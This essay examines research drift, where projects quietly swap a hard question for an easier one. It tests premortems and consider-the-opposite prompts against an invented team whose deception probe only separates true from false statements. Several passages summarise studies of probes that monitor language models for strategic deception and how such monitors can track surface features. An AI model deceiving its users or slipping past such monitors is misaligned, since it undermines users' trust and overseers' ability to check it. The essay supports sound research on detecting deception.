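# Premortems, devil's advocacy and self-red-teaming: do they reveal research drift?

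## What is research drift, and why do researchers miss their own?

Research drift occurs when a project moves from the question its researchers set out to answer to a different one without their noticing. It can happen wherever the original question is hard to test and a related one is easy. The work may be careful and its findings correct, but problems appear later, when someone relies on those findings to settle the original question.

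Researchers and managers use several practices to expose mistakes early. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred view, whatever that person believes. In self-red-teaming, researchers deliberately look for faults in their own work. Groups in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have adapted such practices for their projects. Much of their research concerns systems more capable than any they can test, so they often have to study a stand-in and can easily mistake it for the original.

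The target problem is the question that researchers started a project to answer. Problem substitution, which is central to drift, means answering an easier question instead, in good faith.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a probe can tell when a language model is deceiving its user. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The team has no examples of a model deceiving anyone, so it trains the probe on a large collection of statements labelled true or false. Four months later, the team reports that the probe is 96% accurate on statements held out of the training data.

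The target problem was whether the probe can detect deception, but the team found out whether it can separate true statements from false ones. A model can say something false without deceiving anyone, because it is mistaken or because the user asked for a story. It can also mislead a user with true statements by leaving out an important fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. It distinguishes this from being wrong and from stating known falsehoods without intent to deceive.

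To solve the target problem, the team needed to know how often the probe raises an alarm when the model is deceiving, P(alarm | deception), and when it is not, P(alarm | no deception). The held-out statements include no deception, so the 96% is compatible with any value of P(alarm | deception) from 0 to 1. A detector that never raised an alarm would make no mistakes about deception on this data. If "false" counts as an alarm, the team's probe would raise one for nearly every false statement in the collection, even though none of them involves deception.

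Every progress measure looked good because it tracked the easier question. Accuracy did rise from month to month. More testing of the same sort would not have helped. Even checking whether the probe works on new topics, which most researchers would regard as a demanding test, might not have revealed the problem. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small language model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The researchers cautioned that the probe may have picked up the surface structure of their prompt template, which stayed the same across topics.

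The team also took no step that would have looked strange at the time, since each was a normal part of making a question testable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in safety testing, in which researchers first turn an abstract concept into scenarios or prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a score. In the invented case, the team narrowed deception to false statements and then reduced those to a percentage.

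### The same gap in real probes

Recent experiments show how wide the gap can be. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that, like the invented team's, was trained only on simple true and false statements. They scored it by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks one class of cases above another, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. When the model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, the probe separated its falsehoods from its ordinary honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.628. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe scored 0.070, so it was mostly ranking answers by whether they complied with the instruction.

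That weakness arose partly because the original probe was trained on bare statements but tested on chat conversations. When von Klinski and colleagues put the same training statements into chat form, the role-play score rose to 0.899, but the formatting score only reached 0.105. They then added training examples in which an instruction demanded the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. The resulting probe scored 0.980 on role-play and 1.000 on formatting. Better data can evidently close much of the gap, once somebody has noticed what the old data left out. But even the improved scores measure how well the probe detects falsehood, not necessarily strategic deception. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count role-played falsehoods as lies because they think these harm users in the same way, whereas Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether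 playing a deceptive character is strategic deception at all.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) describes a smaller experiment, a game in which a model learns a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one, and testing it on held-out ally conversations cannot show which. Two such probes were each perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same set of rival conversations. The game is very simple and states the bit in the prompt, so the result shows that such a split can happen but not how often. Jayabahu also cites earlier work in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions transferred well to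 strategic deception, with scores of 0.96 to 0.999. An easier question is therefore sometimes a good stand-in for the harder one, but the invented team has no evidence about whether its own is.

### How drift differs from other mistakes

Overconfidence is too much certainty in an answer to the right question. *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes a clear example, an informal exercise in which three junior alignment researchers had to write a complete plan for a level of a puzzle game before making any move. Each found the level impossible unless some convenient assumption held, gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, and failed. Each then did much the same twice more, and all nine predictions were wrong. This is a tiny sample with no comparison group. But the participants always knew that their goal was to solve the level, and they found out within minutes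 that they had not. The invented team gets no such signal, and it may also be right to be confident in its 96%.

Ordinary error is a fault in answering whichever question the researchers are working on. If the team had let test statements get into its training data, the 96% would be too high, and a careful colleague could find the leak by checking the code. That check could miss drift, because a project can drift even when all its code is correct.

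An openly declared change of question is not drift either, even when the new question is easier. For example, researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, so some choose to detect statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues consider this workaround valuable but probably insufficient on its own. Readers can debate whether it is enough because the researchers announced the change. If the invented team had written in its first week that it would study falsehood, and why it expected the result to carry over to deception, its report would be a modest and honest contribution.

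Wentworth draws the line more broadly in *The Field of AI Alignment*, arguing that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He imagines a researcher, Carol, who glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to approach it and turns to something easier. She may then announce a simplifying assumption, say that the easier version is only a step, or say that it is meant for near-term systems. Most commonly, he thinks, she does not consider whether the easier work bears on the original problem. Wentworth treats all four responses as rationalisations. A critical reviewer replies beneath the essay that much of this is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that the essay is armchair psychology. The essay is opinion and offers no data. Only Carol's last response is drift as defined above, because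 in the other cases she has said something that a colleague can dispute.

### Why the swap goes unnoticed

Kahneman and Frederick (2012) give the best-known psychological account of such swaps in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002. They call the process attribute substitution. When a person has to judge something that does not come readily to mind (the target attribute), they judge a related thing that does (the heuristic attribute) and report that judgement instead.

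In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) describes a strict test of whether people asked about probability judge resemblance instead. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., as tidy, mechanical and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A separate group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields and had told the second group that it was based on tests of dubious validity, so a sound estimate of likelihood should have relied on the size of each field. The two rankings instead correlated at 0.97, which showed that the second group had reported resemblance.

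Kahneman thinks it implausible that educated respondents understood "likely" to mean "similar". In his view, they know what the question is and "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". They miss the substitution because the two questions are similar enough to pass a lax check. In research, a difference in how people understand a word deserves more weight as an explanation, since a team can gradually come to use "deception" to mean "falsehood" without ever agreeing on a definition.

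People can also substitute an answer to something they have recently been thinking about. In a survey that Kahneman cites, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Similarly, a team that looks at an accuracy figure every morning for four months may think of that figure first when somebody asks how the deception project is going. This is an inference, because these experiments tested individuals making quick judgements, while a research project involves many people, written plans and time to think.

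Later work on a well-known puzzle suggests that people may partly sense a mistake and still not correct it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, as if the bat simply cost $1.00, but the right answer is 5 cents. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, compared this puzzle with a control version that has the same structure but no tempting wrong answer. People who gave the tempting answer to the original were less confident in it than in their answer to the control version, so they seem to have partly noticed the discrepancy. But Meyer and Frederick (2023), in 59 studies with a total sample of 72,310, found that the wrong intuition often survives experimenters' attempts to make people reflect. Many people kept to it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted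 it, whereas Kahneman held that people who notice a substitution modify their answer or abandon it.

Incentives can keep a project on the wrong question even if individual judgement is sound. Wentworth imagines two newcomers to alignment. One works on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. The other works on an easier problem, has something to show after a few months, and continues with his funders' support. Funders can see that he is making progress far more easily than they can see whether that progress matters. The invented team faces the same incentive. If it had spent four months failing to construct a single convincing example of deception, it would have stayed closer to its target problem but had less to report.

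### A three-part test

If noticing a swap were enough to correct it, a practice would only have to get people to notice. The bat-and-ball results suggest a more demanding standard. To count as a remedy for drift, a practice has to achieve three things:

- somebody raises the objection that the project answers another question;
- the people who run the project take the objection seriously enough to check it;
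- if the objection holds, the project changes what it does.

A practice can fail at any of these points. The invented team's review might raise twenty worries about sample size and none about deception. Or a junior member might say that false statements are not lies, and the others might agree but move the remark to the report's limitations paragraph. Or everyone might accept the point and carry on because the next batch of statements is ready and no deception data exist. If the practice succeeds, the team could respond without starting again by building a small set of deceptive conversations and testing the probe on them. It could also retitle the report as a study of falsehood, which would turn drift into a declared change of question. The objection may also be mistaken, and a team that checks its stand-in and finds that it works has good reason to continue.

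Experiments on premortems, devil's advocates and similar practices have seldom measured research drift. They usually recorded how confident people were, how many reasons they listed, or how good a decision they reached. Confidence can fall without anyone finding the right reason for doubt; the invented team could lower its estimate from 96% to 90% and still be estimating the wrong thing. A longer list of reasons is more likely to include the one that matters, but counting the reasons doesn't show whether it does. Decision quality is the closest of the three to a measure of drift, since a group that has switched to a different question will tend to decide badly. In a typical experiment, though, the experimenter sets the question and participants answer it within the hour, so it has little chance to change unnoticed as it could over months of research. Improvement on any of these measures is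 therefore indirect evidence about drift, and it is stronger when the task closely resembles a research project whose question can change.

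## What does a premortem bring to light?

The premortem began as a way to get people to voice doubts that they already had. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects often fail because people who have reservations about a plan are reluctant to speak up while it can still be changed. If a leader asks what might go wrong, anyone who answers risks looking unhelpful. Because a premortem takes the failure as given, finding fault becomes the job. The exercise comes at the start of a project, once the team has heard the plan:

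1. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, each person writes down alone every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would usually keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
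4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight, and Klein credits it with much of the exercise's effect.

Klein gives the example of a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting volunteered that one algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so people who needed quick results would wait hours for them. The developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project went on to be highly successful.

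This premortem would pass all three parts of the test for a remedy. But one person already knew about the problem and others already had the solution, so the premortem only had to get them talking. In a project that has drifted, there may be nobody with doubts. The premortem would then have to make people think of something new, which is harder than getting them to speak candidly.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, has a version for individuals called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. A person picks a goal specific enough that they can tell whether they have met it, makes a plan, and imagines that the time has passed and the plan has failed. They ask how surprised they would be, name the most likely cause, and change the plan to deal with it, repeating these steps until failure would really surprise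 them. Someone who plans to exercise every evening might first imagine forgetting and set a reminder, then imagine being sore or busy and reserve the time in advance.

Klein's procedure has no such stopping rule. The rule is useful for many plans, but it could mislead a team that is drifting. Once its deception probe's accuracy started to climb, the invented team would be surprised to fail, so it would stop looking for problems. Requiring a specific goal is also risky, because in the first step of the exercise a team could replace "detect deception", which is hard to check, with "reach 95% on held-out statements", which is easy to check. The rest of the exercise could then produce an excellent plan for answering the wrong question.

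### More reasons or better reasons?

Klein supports his method with a single 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that they found prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins notes in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

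Suppose someone thinking about a possible failure lists ten reasons for it, two of which would turn out to be right. The 1989 result implies that the same person would list about thirteen if they took the failure as certain. All three extra reasons might be wrong, which would leave the person with a longer list to check and no more real causes. Klein's sentence implies that the number of correct reasons would also rise by 30%, from 2 to an average of 2.6. That may be true, but nobody counted correct reasons.

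The stronger claim has nevertheless spread. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites Klein's article as showing that assuming failure improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

Even if a premortem does produce more reasons for failure, that would help a drifting team only if some of the extra reasons differed in kind from the rest.

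### Effects on confidence

The best-known test of the premortem measured confidence. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 flu, according to Collins. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists the five conditions as a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most, by about twice as much as either kind of list. Thinking about weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation, because the cons-only group did that too. Veinott and her colleagues attribute the effect to assuming that the plan had already failed and focusing on the reasons.

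The students then wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. That group's confidence had also fallen the most, so it had more room to rise. The rise was reasonable if the solutions were good, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the students were overconfident at the start, too doubtful in the middle or about right at the end.

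The rebound is especially worrying for a drifting project. The invented team might list ten risks to its probe, find a sensible response to each and feel reassured, without having asked whether the probe is relevant to deception. The premortem would then have made the team more committed to the easier question.

Two small experiments by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, used a more modest plan. Students imagined that their university's IT department had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. They rated their confidence that the plan would succeed from 0 to 100, before and after an exercise. In the first experiment, with 53 students, the premortem group assumed that the plan had completely failed and explained why. A "promortem" group assumed that it had completely succeeded and explained why,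 and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024), and only the premortem group differed from the control group.

The second experiment compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in groups. It found no significant difference in confidence, but with only 43 participants, it could easily have missed a real one. The printed statistics for that comparison are inconsistent, since an F of 0.85 would give a p-value of about 0.36, not 0.772, though neither value is significant. Keysor and colleagues also conclude that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation, but their reported results cover only confidence and how well people felt they understood the plan. They leave the reasons and solutions to future studies.

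In a related 2004 study, Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an upcoming exam when they listed reasons why they might do poorly, a task close to a consider-the-opposite prompt. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and failed. Their students did not do a full premortem, so the failed replication does not overturn Veinott's result, but it is a reason not to assume that writing down causes of failure reliably makes people more cautious.

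### The quality of the risks

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closer to measuring whether the reasons are any good. Collins describes how they recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it would go off near its target.

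A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could check whether a team had named the rare and serious problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks, made better changes to the plan and were better at naming the problems that had actually occurred. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same research, reports three hypothesis tests in which the premortem beat brainstorming.

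This is the strongest evidence that a premortem can reveal something a capable team would otherwise overlook, because the experimenters compared the lists with what actually happened. Dickinson reports that 51 people used the premortem and 50 used brainstorming, but they worked in teams of four to six, so there were only between nine and twelve teams on each side. The missed problems were also ways for a torpedo upgrade to go wrong, and none involved an upgrade that worked perfectly but served no purpose.

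Premortems have also been tested on fraud, which is a better-hidden fault. Dickinson summarises an experiment by Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa (2009), who recruited 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Those who did a premortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed. Fraud resembles drift in that a company's accounts can look healthy while it is going on. But auditors know they are looking for fraud and have a professional vocabulary for its forms, whereas the invented team does not know to look for a swapped question.

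*Premortem light* (2016) tested a shortened premortem with people who had to carry out their plans. The participants, 48 members of a university officer-training programme, completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, took no longer overall, and less often became fixated on an approach that wasn't working. The result on fixation may not apply to research drift, because a team in a field challenge can see from the obstacle that its approach has failed, while a drifted project may meet no such obstacle.

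Two further experiments, also at Michigan Technological University, compared the premortem with an exercise in which people describe the worst case. In one, 72 people individually evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two exercises produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people, alone or in groups, assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the categories of reasons differed between the two exercises. A change of wording can therefore change the kinds of reasons people give, even when it does not increase the number, and adapting the premortem to drift relies on this effect.

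The largest body of practical experience comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems that teams held there over almost eight years. The teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and sessions lasted about three hours. Project teams later went through their activities one by one, using guide lists and lists of risk topics, to look for risks the premortems had missed. Of the 425 risks in the projects' final formal registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems.

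The 74% cannot support EFCOG's conclusion that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. EFCOG's review had no randomised control, and the premortem always came first, so it got the credit for every risk that either method would have found. The activity-by-activity review might have supplied most of the register if it had come first. The figure also doesn't show how many of the risks materialised. Still, it shows that a premortem can fill a risk register quickly, and that sessions averaging 32 risks each still left more than a quarter of the registered risks for a later method to find. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews may have succeeded because the teams were better informed by then or because the guide lists focused their attention. A guide list could include the question of whether the work still addresses the target problem, which a premortem raises only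 if somebody thinks of it.

### Where people place the blame

The most serious challenge to the premortem concerns the kind of cause people name. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a conference poster, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, far more than in any of the experiments above. The work also appeared in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings.

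The participants made predictions or set goals whose outcomes mattered to them. In the first study, 937 people predicted results in the NBA playoffs, and in the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions. In the third, 615 people set health goals, and in the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. Everyone except those with health goals was paid according to how well they did. After making a prediction or setting a goal, people who did a premortem imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined and explained a good outcome, or a "preflection", in which the experimenters did not specify whether the outcome was good or bad. Some did none of these exercises. Each study compared three of these four conditions. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, and reported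 how confident they were. In the pilot, they reported their confidence first.

The premortem again lowered confidence, most clearly compared with the preparade. But it also increased the share of reasons outside the person's control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than skill or effort. Gandhi and her colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias, in which people protect their self-image by blaming circumstances for failure. They found no difference between the conditions in whether people acted to improve their results.

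One possible objection is that outside causes are sometimes the right answer. Somebody who predicts basketball results badly may have been unlucky, so a larger share of outside causes doesn't necessarily mean worse explanations. Another is that these participants worked alone and quickly, whereas in Klein's procedure a group hears the reasons and a manager is expected to change the plan. Teams in the torpedo experiment did make better changes after a premortem, although the experimenters had told them to recommend changes.

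The bias is plausible in project teams too, and Klein's own article contains a hint of it. He cites two of the reasons executives gave for the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project: interest waned when the chief executive retired, and a government agency changed its policies. Both may have been worth knowing, but neither was something the team itself had done.

Drift is always at least partly the team's own doing. If a premortem draws the invented team towards outside causes, the team might write that a larger laboratory published first, that the model's developer withdrew access or that nobody had released any data on deception. The last is close to the truth but leaves out the important part, that the team responded to the missing data by studying something else. Even if a team member did name the swap, the largest set of studies found no difference in action, which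 suggests that naming it might change nothing. On the three-part test for a remedy, those studies give reason to doubt both that the right objection would come up and that the team would act on it.

### Why a drifted project can survive a premortem

A standard premortem would also be limited even if people had no such bias, because it starts from a failure that everyone can see. In EFCOG's script, the project is far over budget and late, there are lawsuits, people have lost their jobs, and former teammates avoid eye contact in the street. The invented team has 96% accuracy, so it would not recognise itself in that description.

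If the team held a premortem in its first week and the leader announced that the deception project had failed spectacularly, the obvious explanations would be that the probe never did better than chance, the labels were full of errors, test statements leaked into the training data, or the computing budget ran out. The team would then check the labels, separate the data properly and reserve more computing time. Four months later, it would have a more reliable answer to whether the probe can tell true statements from false ones, but it still wouldn't know whether the probe detects deception.

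The standard prompt doesn't rule out deception, and a team member could still write that users stopped trusting the detector because it missed a real lie. But many more familiar reasons could come to mind instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team sees a 40% chance that the technical work will go wrong and an independent 10% chance that the results will have no bearing on deception. The probability that the project misses its target is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46. If the team learns only that the project missed its target, the probability that irrelevance is part of the explanation is 0.10/0.46, or about 22%. If it also learns that all the technical work succeeded, that probability rises to 100%, because no other explanation is left.

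This suggests a variant of the premortem for drift, in which the leader says, "Every result held, but we are no closer to solving the target problem. Why?" The invented team can no longer blame noisy labels or poor probe performance, and has to explain how a probe with 96% accuracy could leave it unable to say whether a model is deceiving its user. Somebody might answer that a statement can be false without being deceptive, or that the probe was never tested on a conversation in which the model had a reason to lie. Both answers concern the link between what the team measured and what it wanted to know.

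Existing premortems only partly help with research drift. Behavioral Scientist's *The Study Premortem* proposes one for research, especially large and expensive field studies. Before starting, researchers suppose that they will find no significant effect, then ask why that might have happened and how they could tell. Some alignment researchers similarly list failure modes in a research plan. But a null result is visibly disappointing, whereas the invented team's result was excellent. Asking how one could tell is more useful in the team's case because it leads to a change in the design. The team could add a small set of deceptive conversations before training anything.

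MITRE's *Premortem*, a worksheet from a US non-profit research organisation, comes closer in a different way. MITRE recommends the exercise when a team is deciding or reviewing what would count as success, and asks people to describe what the failure would look like before they discuss its causes. The invented team might notice at that stage that "the probe is inaccurate" and "the probe cannot detect deception" are different failures. But MITRE also tells people to imagine that the project has utterly failed and to use extreme language, which makes them less likely to think of a quiet failure.

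None of the experiments described here tested the "succeeded but irrelevant" variant. The closest used the promortem and the preparade, in which people assumed success, and they give some reason for caution. Students who did the promortem ended up more confident than those who did the premortem. People doing the variant also hear that their work succeeded, and they may remember that better than they remember that it was irrelevant. But people doing the promortem explain a success, whereas people doing the variant explain a failure despite success, so the results may not carry over. The finding that different prompts produce different kinds of reasons is more encouraging, but it comes from comparing two exercises that both assumed things had gone badly.

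The variant works only if the team remembers its target problem. If everyone has come to use "deception" to mean "falsehood", they will take the prompt to mean that they are no nearer to detecting falsehood, and will start looking for technical faults again. Before anyone lists reasons, the leader can reduce this risk by reading out the question exactly as the team first wrote it. EFCOG recommends inviting "wild card" members from outside the project, who might still use the word in its ordinary sense.

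A second weakness is that the variant will produce reasons even when nothing is wrong. People who are told that a result is irrelevant can usually think of an explanation, just as people who are told that a plan has failed can. The work that Jayabahu cites shows that some probes trained on an easier distinction do carry over well to strategic deception. The team therefore still has to check each answer, or it might abandon a good stand-in.

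The timing of a premortem also affects what it can reveal. Klein's exercise takes place at the start, when a project has had no time to drift, and EFCOG prefers an early date because people then feel less guilt about criticising the plan. An early session can catch a mismatch that is already in the plan, but not one that develops in the third month. Dickinson proposes repeating the exercise halfway through, as a "midmortem". He draws on Connie Gersick's 1988 study of eight task groups, which found that around the midpoint of their schedules the groups changed how they worked and became more open to outside intervention, then settled into a course for the rest of the project. Dickinson collected feedback on the idea from 14 business students but did not test whether it improved any project. A midpoint session also has an advantage for detecting drift, which he does not discuss, because the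 team no longer has to imagine that its results held. After two months, the invented team would have real accuracy figures, and the leader could read them out next to the original question and ask what the team can conclude from them about deception.

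## When does considering the opposite change a judgement?

A premortem requires a meeting, but one person can use a consider-the-opposite prompt in a few minutes. The prompt is an instruction to ask how a judgement could be wrong, or how one would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way. It works on results and opinions as well as plans, so a team can use it at any point in a project.

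In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had noticed. They tested a remedy in two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One examined how people read new evidence on social issues. Someone who favours a policy tends to find flaws in a study that counts against it but accept a similarly flawed study that supports it. The other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is an extravert might ask what she enjoys about parties, which even a shy person could answer, and never ask when she prefers to be alone.

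The experimenters told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Participants were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, because the instruction to be unbiased made the experimenters' wishes more obvious and should then have worked better.

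People told to be fair probably think they already are, and the instruction gives them nothing specific to do. If a leader asked the invented team to be more rigorous about its deception probe, the team would probably check its code again.

Similar prompts have worked on other biases. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts in a real-world setting were less affected by a suggested number after listing arguments against it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite other experiments in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows it happened. These experiments used different tasks from those of Lord and colleagues, so they support the general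 idea but don't confirm the size of the original effects. The method doesn't always work, since Munnich and colleagues failed to replicate an exam study that used a similar prompt.

### Why people need a prompt

The usual explanation is that people look for reasons to support an answer they have chosen and seldom look for reasons against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this by asking 200 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer to each question and estimated the probability that it was right. For half of the questions, after choosing, one group had to write the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and another wrote one of each.

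The experimenters measured calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a contrary reason significantly improved calibration. People became slightly less confident and got slightly more answers right, so they adjusted their judgements but seldom reversed them.

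People who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly. Their contrary reasons were seldom independent of the supporting ones, and sometimes merely qualified them. Koriat and colleagues asked another 44 people for reasons on both sides before they chose an answer, but this didn't help either. A research report often has the same structure, a result followed by its limitations. The invented team might write that its probe is 96% accurate, but somewhat less accurate on long statements. In stating that limitation, the team still assumes that accuracy on statements is what matters. The team would do better to ask for the strongest objection on its own, before anyone restates the result.

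In an earlier experiment with 73 volunteers, people listed every reason they could find for and against both options before choosing. Their calibration improved more than it did with a single contrary reason. They also rated the strength of each reason, and Koriat and colleagues correlated these ratings with confidence. The correlation was 0.66 for the first reason supporting the chosen answer, and 0.00 and −0.02 for the two kinds of contrary reason.

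Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to produce contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide how confident to be in each answer. If research teams do the same, a fatal objection might lower their confidence no more than a trivial one would. The remedy would then fail the second part of the three-part test, because the team would raise the objection without giving it its proper weight.

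### Does it have to be the opposite?

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman describe a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they judged it more likely. Asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well reduces this effect, and Hirt and Markman wanted to know why.

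People who have explained two possible outcomes of an event might split the difference between them. They might instead become confused and choose the middle of the scale. Or they might find the second outcome easy to explain, realise that the event is less predictable than they had thought, and start imagining further outcomes for themselves.

An event with only two outcomes cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Hirt and Markman used events with several. For example, a pupil who moves from special education into an ordinary class might improve, stay the same or get worse. Suppose one group explains why the pupil might improve and why they might not change, while another explains why the pupil might get worse and why they might not change. If people settle on a prediction between the two outcomes they explained, the first group should be more optimistic. If they imagine further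 outcomes, both groups should make about the same prediction, based on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine.

Across three experiments, people who explained two outcomes made less biased judgements than people who explained one. In the first two experiments, bias fell even when the two outcomes were not opposites, and the evidence suggested that participants had also considered other possibilities without being asked. The third experiment showed that the alternative had to seem plausible to reduce bias.

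This matters for drift because an easier question is seldom the opposite of the target problem. "Does the probe detect falsehood?" is an alternative to "Does it detect deception?", and the answer to both could be yes. A team can therefore ask, "What else could explain this result?" The invented team might answer that the probe responds to falsehood, or to how common a statement is in ordinary text. In the formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues, a probe mostly tracked whether answers complied with an instruction, a possibility that someone might have thought of by asking what else could explain the result. A far-fetched explanation would probably do little to change a team's judgement. The experiments also differ from research practice, because Hirt and Markman's participants imagined different outcomes of the same event, whereas a drifting team has to think of a different question.

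### How many contrary reasons to ask for

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing ten contrary reasons worked less well than listing two. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the actual outcome was if they had not known it. A control group made its estimate without learning the outcome.

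| What students did | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48.3% |
| Learned the outcome, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Learned the outcome, asked for 2 contrary thoughts | 54.3% |
| Learned the outcome, asked for 10 contrary thoughts | 68.0% |

Knowing the outcome made it seem about 10 percentage points more likely, and having to list 10 contrary thoughts added about 10 more. Students asked for 10 thoughts produced 8.8 on average, but they gave the task a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for 2. Sanna and colleagues argue that people treat this difficulty as evidence that there were few ways the Gurkhas could have won.

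The experiment gives weaker support for asking for two thoughts. The 54.3% from students who listed two was not significantly different from the 58.2% from students who listed nothing, or from the 48.3% from those who did not know the outcome. Listing two thoughts avoided the backfire, but it did not clearly reduce the bias.

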